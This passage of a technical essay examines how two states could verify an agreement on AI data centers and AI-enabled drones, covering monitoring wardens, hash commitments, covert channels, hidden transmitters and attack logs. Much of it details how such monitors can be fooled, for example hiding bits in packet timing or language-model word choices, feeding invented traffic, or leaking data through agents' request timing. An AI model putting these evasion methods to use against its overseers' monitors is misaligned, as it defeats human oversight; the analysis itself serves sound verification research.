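A party can still cheat by stopping before it reveals its number. If B reveals first, A knows the result before it has to reveal its own number, and it could pretend that its generator has failed whenever it dislikes the result. The agreement would have to limit such failures. Cheating this way also becomes less useful if the generators commit to long lists of numbers that the warden uses in strict order, because A would have to throw away a whole list to avoid one number. Cankaya and colleagues propose preparing the numbers in bulk, though their reason is to keep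 packets from waiting for the generators.

Neither side has to trust whoever built the warden. Both sides know the agreed numbers, and splitters give each a copy of the warden's output, so either can tell whether the warden used different numbers.

| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | B | A recomputes the hashes and checks its copy of everything sent to B |
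| Re-timer for the hashes | A | B's processor compares the re-timer's output with what it sent |
| Random number generators | Each side relies on its own | One honest generator makes the result random |
| Active warden | Neither side has to trust it | Both compare its output with the agreed numbers |
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Both can inspect them |
| Guards, walls and cabling | Both | Both monitor the site |

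The last two rows matter most for a portable device. With this design, A and B don't have to trust the same processor, but they still have to trust the same glass parts and the same room. A splitter shows only what leaves along one fiber, so it can't show that B's hash processor has no radio transmitter or that A hasn't laid a second cable around the device.

### Storage, cost and the number of checks

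To find out whether the design is affordable, Cankaya and colleagues deliberately chose a wasteful case. They assume 100,000 AI chips that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second. Every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging, and the device computes a separate hash for each packet. The traffic then comes to

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second.

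Over a year, A would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At early-2026 prices of €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the paper puts at less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. B's hashes would need another 200 petabytes. These figures leave out servers, electricity and spare copies, but the pessimistic assumptions about traffic offset much of that. Computing one hash for every 100 packets would reduce B's storage to 2 petabytes.

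Speed is not a serious obstacle either. The team expects to use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits a second, more than the 320 in this example, and would occupy roughly 13 percent of an FPGA that costs about $4,000. An attacker at the chip factory also can't know which circuit the buyer will load, apart from a few fixed parts. This resembles the argument for using a 1970s processor in a warhead detector, though an FPGA is much more complicated. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts.

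B doesn't have to check every record. If 0.1 percent of the records are false and B challenges 3,200 at random, the probability that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96 percent,

however much traffic there is. This is reassuring for a data center, where a large forbidden project would presumably leave many false records. But in the gateway's traffic, one forbidden order to fire might be a single record in 100,000, and 3,200 random challenges would then have only a 3 percent chance of finding it.

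Another problem is that B can guess short messages. If each hash covers only one token, B could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary, each with the standard packaging, and look up which one matches. With a specialized chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, B could recover about seven tokens of meaningful text within a month. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

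A gateway would be more exposed to guessing than a chatbot, because military messages are often short and follow a fixed format. If an order consists of a drone's number and the word "release", B could guess it in a fraction of a second. A would have to add a secret random number to each message, as in the commitments described at the start. The coin-flip protocol can't supply this number, because B's generator would have access to it.

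### Network taps and the wider system

A network tap copies the traffic on a link, usually without interrupting it. Taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Cankaya mentions that the German stock exchange used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and record its network traffic. But an exchange can choose a supplier it trusts, whereas A and B can't agree on one they both trust.

Baker and colleagues want to put monitoring taps that both sides trust inside the data center, on the links between servers or even between individual AI chips. Both sides would use the same design, keep it as simple as possible and examine it together. The Prover would scan the devices, dismantle a random sample and limit what the devices can send. The Verifier would rely on a supply chain it trusts and on tamper-evident enclosures. Baker and colleagues expect these measures to be challenging.

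Taps at these points can reveal much more about what the chips are computing, but they have to handle far more data. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would probably have to record only random samples. Baker and colleagues say that determining from those samples whether the chips ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem. The Secure Gateway Device avoids both difficulties because it is at the boundary, where it can hash everything, but it can't detect a forbidden computation whose results never leave the building. The boundary is the right place to monitor A's gateway because B is worried about orders that travel from the network to the drone.

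Encryption complicates both designs. Baker and colleagues note that tapped data is useful only if the Prover leaves it unencrypted or shares the key, which may weaken its security. The Secure Gateway Device could instead hash the encrypted data while A stores the keys, so a verification facility could decrypt the selected records later. But if A chooses the keys freely, it could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a coin-flip protocol might also generate the keys.

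In the MIRI paper, the monitor is part of a larger system. Monitors record everything, and the Verifier later picks random samples for the three computers to examine in a sealed room inside the Prover's data center. If the three disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. Cankaya argues that such a system doesn't have to be perfect, because a state that wants its cheating to stay secret has to get past every layer of detection on every attempt. This argument depends on the state losing more from being caught than it could hope to gain from cheating, which is less certain in a war.

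One reader of the online draft disputed Cankaya's claim that the system needs no mutually trusted chips. The reader wrote that both sides need at least a trusted way to track chips, since a government and its companies could secretly build a data center together. Cankaya agreed, but considered the problem outside the paper's scope and thought its solutions would be more political than technical. The objection also applies to A and B, since A could have undeclared gateways.

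His own, longer list of open questions includes how to install the monitors securely, how to power them, and what kind of alarm could still reach the outside world if the two sides' processors disagree. The most advanced active warden he knows of is a reprogrammed network switch from Rice University, and nobody has yet built a warden directly into the circuits of an FPGA.

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop where about 40 people discussed how to build such systems. They were still planning small demonstrations, including whether to use network cards with their own processors, which are easier to experiment with, or FPGAs, which are more secure. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of people and money. Its work is aimed at data centers, so an engineer building a monitor for a drone gateway would have to start by adapting these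 designs.

### Size, power and radio

A portable gateway handles much less data than a data center. If 100 drones each send video at 2 megabits a second, the total is 25 megabytes a second, 1/1,600 of the traffic in the data-center example. A day's record is about 2.2 terabytes, which fits on one drive. At one hash a second, B's share is less than 3 megabytes a day.

Power is a bigger problem. The design needs at least five active components: the warden, the hash processor, the re-timer and two random number generators. If small versions of these drew 3 watts each, together they would use 360 watt-hours a day, which requires about 2 kilograms of batteries. A truck could carry that easily, but it would be a noticeable load in a soldier's backpack. Engineers normally save power by combining several functions on one chip, but here that would bring back a single processor that both A and B have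 to trust.

The radio link is harder to monitor, because an optical splitter copies light in a fiber and can't copy a radio signal. The monitor would therefore have to sit on a short piece of fiber inside the gateway, between the radio and the connection to A's network. This is practical, but the monitor can't observe what the radio transmits. Even if the warden sends packets to the radio at perfectly regular intervals, the radio, which belongs to A, can delay some of them to pass a hidden message to the drone. Making the radio transmit constantly at a fixed rate would remove most of its freedom to vary the timing, but it would also drain the battery and help an enemy locate the gateway.

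A would also have to decide whether to monitor messages before or after they are decrypted. If the gateway decrypts the drones' messages first, as in the data center, B's hash processor handles readable military orders. A would probably prefer to keep the keys itself and have the processor hash the encrypted messages. But using the coin-flip protocol to produce those keys would be much riskier here than in a data center, because B's generator would hold every key and B can intercept A's radio signals. If the generator leaked the keys, or B captured it, B could read the messages. A might instead commit to one secret number before the mission and derive every key from it by a fixed rule. This would prevent A from choosing individual keys while keeping them hidden from B's equipment.

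The hashes also have to reach B. In a data center they travel along a fiber that both sides can watch. A gateway in the field could send them by radio, but that carries the same risks as the drones' status signals. It could also store them until the next inspection, but if that is a month away, A has a month to replace the stored hashes along with the messages. As a compromise, A's own network could carry the hashes to a fixed site once a day, signed by B's hash processor so that A can't alter them undetected on the way. The signing key would then be inside a device in A's possession, and a laboratory might be able to extract it.

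Delayed delivery also prevents B from recording when each hash arrives. B needs those times to detect orders that come too quickly for a person to have looked at the picture. B's processor would therefore need its own clock, and the agreement could require it to round times to the nearest second. That is precise enough to distinguish a tenth of a second from ten seconds, and it leaves fewer digits in which to hide information.

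Because random challenges are so unlikely to find a single forbidden order, B would want to check every order to fire. But B can't tell which hashes are orders to fire, since all hashes look alike. Cankaya suggests that the Prover could supply a list of what each group of hashes contains, which the verification facility would check later. A could leave a forbidden order off the list, but if each drone's release module counted how often it had opened the latch, B could compare the counts with the list and ask about any difference. This check would only work for drones that return.

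### Without a guarded room

The secure room is the hardest part of the data-center design to reproduce in the field. Without it, A could open the gateway, disconnect the fiber that leads to the monitors, and plug in a small computer that sends them invented traffic, while the real orders travel over another cable. Both monitors would receive the same invented messages, their hashes would match, and A could produce every record that B asks for. Adding a third monitor would not help, because the attack does not require A to compromise any processor.

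In a data center, guards and cameras are supposed to prevent this. Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite and regards seals and physical unclonable functions as useful additional layers. He doubts that, without guards, it will be possible to fully protect hardware from tampering by a highly capable adversary in the near future, if ever. A portable gateway would have to rely almost entirely on those additional layers. A and B could put the radio, the fiber and all the processors in one tamper-evident enclosure, so that A would have to open it to reroute the traffic. The monitor's evidence would then be only as reliable as the enclosure, which A could try to defeat while it had the gateway to itself for months at a time.

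A also has to worry that B's hash processor might contain a tiny transmitter that reveals the gateway's position to a missile. Sensors can search for unexpected radio signals in a quiet server room, but the search is much harder beside a working military radio. A could enclose B's processor in a metal box with its own battery and let only glass fibers through the wall, since glass doesn't conduct electricity. The box would add weight, and to change the battery, A would have to open the box or bring in B's inspectors to do it.

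The equipment will also fail sometimes, and A will want its orders to get through when it does. A splitter can feed B's hash processor a copy of the traffic, so that a failure interrupts the hashes but not the orders. A failure of the warden would interrupt the orders, because all traffic has to pass through it. A could build the warden, since both sides can check its output, but A would probably still want a switch to bypass it in an emergency. B would then have to find out how often A uses the switch and whether the emergencies are real. Leaving out the warden would make the gateway more reliable, but it would let hidden messages pass in the headers and timing, and an order to fire can be as short as one bit.

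A and B could try to keep the authorization of orders to fire in a guarded room, instead of making the monitor portable. Every order to fire would need a signature from a machine at a fixed command post, and the machine would sign only after a person there had pressed a button. Both sides would watch the machine generate its key, and the drones' release modules would accept only orders signed with that key. The portable gateways could then delay or lose an order, but they couldn't create one. The monitor would sit beside the signing machine, with mains power, a fiber to B's receiver, and guards from both countries.

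B would get much better evidence from this arrangement than from a sealed box in a backpack. However, A's drones could fire only while connected to the command post, and B would know which building to destroy first. A might accept these drawbacks for a few long-range weapons that its leaders already control centrally. It would be much less likely to accept them for thousands of cheap drones at the front, where units have to keep fighting after they lose contact with headquarters.

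## Hidden channels and undeclared transmitters

Wherever A and B put the monitor, its evidence covers only the link it sits on. Matching hashes show that A kept a true record of the content that passed along that link, but they don't rule out a second message hidden in the same packets or a radio that bypasses the link. In a data center, either might let A get the results of a forbidden computation out. At the gateway, either might let a program on A's network order a drone to fire, or let a rigged component pass A's secrets to B.

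### Room for a second message

A covert channel is a way of passing information that the designers of a link did not intend. One exists wherever the sender has a choice that makes no difference to the visible message. For example, the choice of port can carry nearly 15 bits per connection, and the gaps between packets can carry bits as well. A could also put a message in the payload in place of data that looks like noise, such as the last digit of a temperature reading or the faintest detail in a video image.

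An active warden can deal with ports and gaps because neither affects the content. It can't safely rewrite the payload, because it has no way to determine which details matter. Cankaya and colleagues therefore rely on rules for such data, such as a limit on the chip temperatures and precise timestamps that may leave a data center. The verification facility can check compliance later because the hashes cover the payload.

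A warden also closes only the channels its designers thought of. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025) point out in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels* that each countermeasure is closely tied to one way of hiding data, so general protection is hard to design.

### What a warden removed in tests

The best measurements come from a reprogrammed network switch built at Rice University. In *NetWarden* (2020), Xing, Kang and Chen gave an attacker full control of a server and had the attacker try to leak a 2,048-bit encryption key to an accomplice outside. They used realistic data-center traffic and placed the accomplice close to the server, which made the timing easier to read.

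| Where the attacker hid the key | Without the warden | With the warden |
|---|---|---|
| Identification number of each packet | 16 bits per packet | Nothing |
| Starting number of each connection | 32 bits per connection | Nothing |
| Acknowledgments of received data | 11 bits per packet | Nothing |
| Receive window | 16 bits per packet | 2 bits per packet |
| Gaps between packets | Almost every bit readable if the gaps differed by more than 400 microseconds | No better than guessing |

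The receive window limits how much more data the other computer may send. It has to vary for the connection to work well, so the warden couldn't simply hold it constant. The remaining 2 bits per packet can carry the whole key in 1,024 packets, compared with 128 without the warden.

The switch added at most about a tenth of a microsecond of delay and ran at nearly 100 gigabits a second. But it sent suspicious connections to an ordinary server for some of the processing, and that server could handle only 4.5 gigabits a second.

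Xing and colleagues also trusted the warden and excluded leaks through the payload, assumptions that would not hold between A and B. Their system detects suspicious timing by comparing traffic with normal examples that the network's administrator has collected. Here the administrator is A, which could supply examples that already contain hidden messages. It is safer to re-time every packet, as the Secure Gateway Device would. *Delay Normalization Technique to Disrupt Covert Timing Channels Using Active Warden* (Uttarwar and Dakhane, 2025) reports that a warden effectively prevented covert timing communication in experiments.

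Even if packets leave on a fixed schedule, A could signal through the number and order of packets in each batch. If the device releases packets every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, each batch can contain up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the number of packets in a batch could carry about 19 bits, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of the packets could carry far more, because A controls all the connections. Ten packets from ten connections can leave in 3.6 million different orders, enough to carry almost 22 bits. The warden could counter both methods by sending a fixed number of packets per connection in a fixed order. A could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which is much slower. These figures are estimates rather than measurements.

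### Rules for the payload

The payload is by far the largest remaining leak in the data-center design. A language model chooses partly at random among likely words, so A could pick the words that spell out a hidden message. B can make this harder by having the verification facility repeat the computation with the same random numbers. But AI chips don't always round numbers in the same way, so the check has to tolerate small differences. Drawing on earlier research, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could hide about 0.1 bit per token in these differences. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

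200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to bring out a one-terabyte AI model in less than three days.

This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and A controls all the output. The leak would shrink toward zero if the facility could repeat each computation exactly. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that exact repetition is practical even for large commercial models, provided that A records details such as the software version and which requests the chips processed together.

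Recomputation doesn't help with a drone's video, because nobody can film the same scene again. The agreement would have to limit the payload directly. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that controls AI agents, shows that an agent can still leak information when the system blocks raw data. The agent can choose when to send a request, whether to send it, how long to make it and which of several acceptable wordings to use. The design counters this with fixed time slots, blocks of equal size and standard forms. Its stated aim is to reduce the leak to a low rate that operators can monitor, because it can't eliminate it.

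An agreement could also set a numerical limit on hidden data. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a monitor that gives each destination a budget of hidden bits, which refills at a set rate. The monitor treats a string of *n* characters in base64, a common way of writing data with 64 characters, as able to hide up to 6*n* bits. Once the budget is empty, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

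By the same count, a 100-character message on A's gateway could hide 600 bits. A standard form that let operators choose only one of 100 drones, one of 8 commands and one of 1,000 map squares would allow 800,000 possible messages, so each could carry at most 20 bits. But operators would be unable to explain anything the form doesn't cover, which could be dangerous in combat.

Automatically rewording messages could also limit hidden communication. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), which evaluates defenses against hidden messages in language model output, cites experiments in which paraphrasing substantially restricted such messages. It also warns that any such defense must be tested for its effect on the meaning of legitimate text. Rewording could, for example, change the meaning of a military order such as "hold fire until the convoy has passed."

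A can send information by letting messages disappear. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 200,000 chips has about 96 hardware failures a day. If A faked these failures and chose where each one cut off an answer, it could send about 1,000 bits a day. B would have to look for suspicious failure rates.

A radio link loses far more packets, so A can hide more information in the losses. If 5 out of every 100 packets are normally lost, there are about 75 million ways to choose which five. A could therefore send up to 26 bits per 100 packets if it controlled every loss. The warden could add random losses to disrupt the hidden message, as Cankaya and colleagues suggest for data centers, but A is unlikely to accept a device that deliberately drops orders to its weapons.

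### How much leakage is too much

One hidden bit per packet sounds harmless. But on a link that carries a million packets a second, it adds up to

1,000,000 bits ÷ 8 × 86,400 seconds = 10.8 gigabytes a day.

On a link with only 100 packets a second, leaking a gigabyte would take more than two years. However, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 2.56 seconds, and B could use it to read every message it protects.

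| Hidden rate | One-bit order to fire | 256-bit key | 10-megabyte vision model | One-terabyte AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits a day | About 90 seconds | 6 hours | 219 years | 22 million years |
| 100 bits a second | 0.01 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 9 days | 2,500 years |
| 1 million bits a second | Immediate | Immediate | 80 seconds | 3 months |
| 40 million bits a second | Immediate | Immediate | 2 seconds | 2.3 days |

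How much leakage A and B can tolerate therefore depends on what information needs protecting. A warden that cuts a leak to 100 bits a second protects a large AI model very well against theft, but gives a key almost no protection. Cankaya and colleagues accept that trying to block every bit is probably futile. In a data center, slowing the leak is often enough, since most useful results are much larger than a slow channel can carry.

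At the gateway, the forbidden message may be a single bit, and it travels toward the device B wants to restrict. The data-center design from Cankaya and colleagues does not limit hidden messages in incoming data, because users' questions can contain almost anything. For A's drones, the interlock on the weapon is a better safeguard, because a hidden bit that reaches the AI still can't open the latch without a signed order.

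### Radios that nobody declared

A could also bypass the monitored link. If a second transmitter elsewhere in A's network sent a correctly signed order straight to the drone, the order wouldn't appear in the gateway's records, even if the gateway had accurately recorded all the traffic passing through it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that no such route exists, and list radio emissions, signals on power lines and heat as channels their design doesn't cover.

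Almost anything that changes can carry a signal. A status light that blinks a thousand times a second can send a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second. A fan or motor can signal by changing pitch, and a processor can signal by switching between busy and idle, which changes the current on its supply line. Heat is much slower. If a machine can change its temperature noticeably only once a minute, sending the same key takes more than four hours. Signals can also enter through the drone's camera, because a light or a painted mark on the ground can send information to its software.

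To look for undeclared radios, B's inspectors could put the device in a shielded chamber, a metal-lined room that keeps out broadcasts and telephone signals. Anything their antennas picked up would then come from the device or the test equipment. They would run the device through its normal tasks, record the signals over a wide range of frequencies and compare them with A's declaration. Manufacturers already use such chambers to check that products don't interfere with each other, but they only look for signals strong enough to disrupt other devices, while B has to find signals that a state has tried to hide.

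Suppose a hidden transmitter sends one hundredth-of-a-second burst each day. If B's receiver covers only 1 percent of the frequencies at a time, a full day of testing has about a 1 percent chance of catching it. Receivers that cover every frequency at once would catch it within a day, but if the bursts came once a month, a one-day test would have only about a 3 percent chance of catching one. A transmitter that waits for a coded signal could stay silent however long the test lasts. Long silences are a realistic concern, since one of the NSA's implants in network equipment reported back only after several months.

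The test is even less useful against a hidden receiver, which doesn't need to transmit. This is a serious limitation for A's drones, because a forbidden order is sent to the drone.

### Looking for the hardware instead

B can search for a dormant radio by comparing every component with the drawings and parts list. This works best for parts large enough to see. An antenna is often about a quarter of a wavelength long, which is 3 centimeters at Wi-Fi's 2.4 gigahertz but only 1.25 millimeters at 60 gigahertz, small enough to fit inside a chip's package.

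Security teams search rooms for listening devices with a nonlinear junction detector, which sends out radio waves and picks up the characteristic echo from semiconductors, even if they are switched off. It can find a microphone in a plaster wall, but it is less useful on a drone, which is full of semiconductors that belong there. Searching for extra radios also fails if A's software makes the declared radio transmit on an undeclared frequency.

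B can also look for a hidden transmitter by measuring the drone's power draw. While it waits, however, the transmitter might draw only ten millionths of a watt. If the drone's electronics draw one watt on standby and this varies by 1 percent, the normal variation is a thousand times larger than the transmitter's draw. Sending even a brief message takes more power, but B has to be measuring when it is sent.

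Acoustic and vibration sensors can help detect someone drilling into an enclosure or moving a rack, but they won't detect a circuit that was there from the start and makes no noise.

Shielding a device avoids the need to find every transmitter hidden in it. A could keep B's hash processor in a closed metal box, as suggested for the gateway, and test the box instead of proving that the processor contains no radio. B can't shield A's drone this way because the drone needs an antenna to receive orders and a window for its camera.

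### A boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed

A digital perimeter extends the idea of the shielded box to a whole building, with a physical or digital boundary that data can't cross without B noticing. One version is an air gap, which has no communication links, so people have to carry data in and out. Another puts monitors on every permitted link, and perhaps a second set around each group of computers inside so that A would have to defeat at least two. A third uses keys from both A and B to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither can read a stolen copy alone.

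All three depend on secure walls, so A and B have to establish that no equipment inside can communicate by another route, and then control everyone and everything that enters. Small drones make it harder to control entry because they could carry a transmitter into the building.

Removable storage shows how strict the controls must be. A memory card that holds a terabyte is about the size of a fingernail. If someone carries one out every day, the leak averages

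8 trillion bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 93 million bits a second,

more than twice the worst case for hidden messages in AI output. Guards therefore have to search people as carefully as the monitors examine packets. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and interviews with staff among their layers of verification. These could reveal a smuggled card that no network monitor would record, although they depend on how many people know about it and how loyal they are.

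A drone in the field has no digital perimeter. It moves through places that B can't inspect, and anyone nearby could plug in a memory card or send it a signal. Its enclosure can protect the electronics, but radio signals and light must pass through it for the drone to be useful. A returning drone can also carry stored data past every network monitor. A and B could still build a perimeter around a hall of stored drones, a workshop or the command post that signs orders, and rely on other evidence once the drones leave.

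### When a sensor gives away the device

More sensors would make undeclared activity harder to hide, but each one is a new channel that B could exploit. The danger is greatest for equipment whose location is secret. Suppose A puts a military data center in a shipping container. Both sides inspect the hardware, then A moves the container wherever it likes, and sensors inside report through A's network whether anyone has opened it. This arrangement, which is only a proposal, would let B check the container without knowing where it is, provided the sensor data doesn't reveal the location.

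If B knows when and where a loud noise occurred, B can calculate a sensor's distance from it using the time the sensor registered it. Several such events can reveal the sensor's position. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so a timestamp accurate to a thousandth of a second fixes the distance to within about a third of a meter. Rounding the timestamp to the nearest second blurs the distance by a few hundred meters, or by several kilometers for an earth tremor, which can travel 6 kilometers a second. A radio pulse travels so fast that the same rounding hides the distance completely. Detailed power readings could also show which grid the container is connected to, because mains frequency fluctuates in the same pattern across a whole grid.

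A could shield the container against noise and electromagnetic pulses, use less precise sensors and blur the timing of their readings. It could also insist that the raw readings go only to a protected computer, which reports to B whether they indicate tampering. A would have to examine the program on that computer closely, because B might write one that reveals information about location instead. These measures would reduce the risk, but none is perfect.

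Sensors can also reveal what the equipment is doing. A thousand power readings a second can leak an AI chip's data, so A could instead supply one average per minute. This is far safer for A but still shows roughly how much computing took place, which may be all B needs in a data center. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters to estimate total computing and compare it with the work the operator has declared. Suitable sensors may still have to be designed, and researchers need better ways to predict how much power a given AI task should use.

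Even the number of hashes can reveal how much traffic a military gateway carries. If the monitor computes one for every 100 messages, B might receive 100 hashes on a quiet day and 1,000 on the day before an attack. Sending one hash every second, regardless of traffic, would hide the difference. An eavesdropper can learn similar things from the size and timing of encrypted packets. *NetShaper*, a system that disguises these patterns, lets its operator choose how much extra bandwidth and delay to accept for stronger privacy, but a battery-powered gateway can tolerate little of either.

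The precautions that protect A also make violations harder to detect. If a hidden one-watt transmitter transmits for a hundredth of a second, it raises the gateway's average power over that minute by less than 0.2 milliwatts. For a gateway that draws 15 watts, this is about one part in 90,000, which is too small for B to notice. To catch the transmission, B would need readings every few milliseconds, which A has good reason to refuse.

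## Checking afterwards how a device was used

Even if B could establish that A's drone has no hidden radio, runs only the approved model and can't fire without a signed order, B still wouldn't know how A uses it. If the agreement requires an operator to look at the target before approving an attack, A could skip that step in some attacks without changing the drone, software or gateway. Inspecting them wouldn't reveal the violation, so B needs evidence about each attack.

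### Recording an attack without revealing it

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to collect evidence for checking, after an attack, whether a person controlled it. Gubrud and Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want a treaty against autonomous weapons. They consider it virtually impossible to verify in advance that a remotely controlled weapon has no autonomous mode, because switching to one may take only a software change and states would find a software inspection far too intrusive.

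The operator's console for A's drone would record the video and other data on the screen, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also record codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, which could come from physical keys that the weapon needs to work. A would keep this record, and a "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are public, would hash the part from just before and during the order to attack and store the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".

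A second glass box on the drone records when the weapon fires and hashes the drone's data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier to the drone, which gives the drone's box evidence that the console and drone were in contact. An international treaty organization visits periodically, checks that the boxes work and copies the identifiers. If an attack later looks suspicious, the organization asks A for the record, hashes it and compares the result with the identifier it copied.

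Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, add that there could be a quota of random checks. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, says that an inquiry could also be prompted by reactions too fast for a person, or by a swarm that splits into more independent groups than A could plausibly have operators for. He would delay the inquiry until the record no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year.

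The 2013 paper calls the scheme a conceptual sketch, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that it still needed development, testing and a systematic study of cheating. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks.

Gubrud and Altmann compare the times in the two boxes to show that the order came before the shot, but clock drift could make this comparison wrong. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by more than a second a day, while a radio order may arrive in a fraction of a second. If jamming cuts the drone off from satellite time signals for a day, its clock could place the shot before the order even though A complied. A and B could avoid relying on clocks by sending the console's hash with the order and including it in the drone's record of the shot. Nobody could have included the hash before it existed, so the console's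 record must be older.

### One hash for a million records

According to Gubrud and Altmann, a thief who stole the organization's database would find only meaningless strings. But each string comes with a time, so the database would show how many attacks A had made and when. A could hide both by putting the times inside the hashed records and combining the records in a Merkle tree, a structure that commits to many records with a single hash.

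Suppose A has four records, *m*₁ to *m*₄. It picks a secret random number for each and computes four commitments:

*h*₁ = H(*r*₁, *m*₁), *h*₂ = H(*r*₂, *m*₂), *h*₃ = H(*r*₃, *m*₃), *h*₄ = H(*r*₄, *m*₄).

It then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄), *R* = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

B receives only *R*, the root of the tree. If B later asks for the third record, A reveals *m*₃ and *r*₃, along with the hashes *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. B computes *h*₃ from *m*₃ and *r*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and checks that the result is *R*. The other three records stay secret.

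Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. With 2^20 (1,048,576) records, a proof for any one of them needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the commitments would take up about 34 megabytes.

The root has the same length whether there are four records or a million. If A sends one root every midnight for its whole fleet, B can't tell from it how many drones flew or when they attacked. Opening a record would reveal a limit on the number of records, however, because a proof with two hashes means that there were at most four that day. A can prevent this by using a tree of the same size every day and filling the empty places with dummy entries, which are commitments to random data.

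Dummies make random checks less useful. Suppose a tree has 1,024 entries, of which 50 are attacks. If B picks 100 entries at random, it will find about five attacks and can estimate from them that A made about 50. With a million entries and the same 50 attacks, A's secret would be much safer, but B would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding any attack in 100 picks. B would do better to ask about attacks that it has observed itself, since dummies don't affect those checks.

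A daily root also gives A almost 24 hours to try to replace the hash of an attack made just after midnight. A Merkle tree can prove that a record is in the set, but not that every attack has a record.

### False and missing records

A hash prevents A from changing a record later but doesn't make the record true. A could let the AI choose the target and fire while a soldier at the console presses a button whenever a lamp lights up. The hands, command and times in the record would all be real. A could also feed invented video to the console. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave an order, and aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. B would want attestation that the console runs the agreed logging software, but that would not reveal that the soldier was only responding to a lamp.

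B's best check is to compare the record with evidence that A doesn't control. If the video shows a truck on a dry road and B has a satellite picture, taken at the same time, of that road under water, A will struggle to explain the difference. A had to commit to the video before it knew what pictures B had, so it can't change the video to match them. This makes faking a record risky, but the check works better for the scene at the target than for the decision at the console, which B can't photograph.

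One-way attack drones destroy their own records on impact. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before it hits, and that the station compute both hashes. All the evidence would then come from A's building, and the link would have to work in the last seconds of the flight, when jamming is most likely. Suppose A launches 100 drones and loses contact with 30 of them shortly before they hit. B can't tell from the 30 incomplete records whether operators had approved those attacks before contact was lost or the drones had finished on their own. The agreement could count any attack without a complete record as a violation, but B could then make an honest A look guilty by jamming its drones.

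Wreckage may fill some of the gaps. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) draws on drone forensics, which examines recovered drones for flight logs, images and video they may still hold. Commitments would make this evidence more convincing to other countries, because B couldn't invent a flight log that matches a hash A had already handed over. However, anything the drone recorded after its last transmission would have no hash to match.

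Storing the records is harder on long missions. An underwater drone that patrols for six months and records 50 megabits of sensor data a second would collect about 97 terabytes. Keeping only the five minutes around each attack would reduce this to 1.9 gigabytes per attack, which an ordinary memory card can hold. But the drone might have spent hours choosing the target before those five minutes began. The drone may also be unable to send hashes while submerged, in which case A would have sole access to it when it returns, before B collects anything.

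A could also attack from a console that has no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon and let inspectors examine its box, but this doesn't cover weapons that A never declares. For declared drones, the release module could keep the latch closed until it receives the console's hash, so that no attack could bypass the log. A fault in the logging equipment would then disarm the drone, so A might accept only a counter that reveals missing records afterwards.

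### Whether a person really decided

iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019) is a four-page overview for policymakers from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems). It discusses the difficulty of demonstrating human control and raises concerns about logging proposals of this kind.

Human control of A's drones is hard to demonstrate even with an accurate log. A drone might examine 200 vehicles in a valley, discard 199 and present the last one to an operator, who approves the attack two seconds later. The log would correctly show that a person ordered the attack, but the AI would have done most of the choosing. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that target selection, as military doctrine understands it, narrows a pool of candidates in stages. If he is right, a record that begins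 shortly before the order leaves out most of the selection.

A and B could respond by recording the earlier stages too, including the candidates the AI rejected, but the logs would then need more storage and contain more secrets. They could also write rules about things a log can show. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the operator may have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack. A and B might add a minimum viewing time or limit the number of drones per operator. If one operator approved 120 attacks in an hour, the records would show an average of 30 seconds for each, and the treaty organization could decide whether that was enough.

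No log can show how carefully the operator thought during those 30 seconds. Gubrud and Altmann also set a stricter standard, under which the commander must be able to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine to recognize the target. That would remove much of the benefit of the image classification that A and B's agreement allows, and a recording could hardly show what the commander relied on.

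### Analysis in a neutral facility

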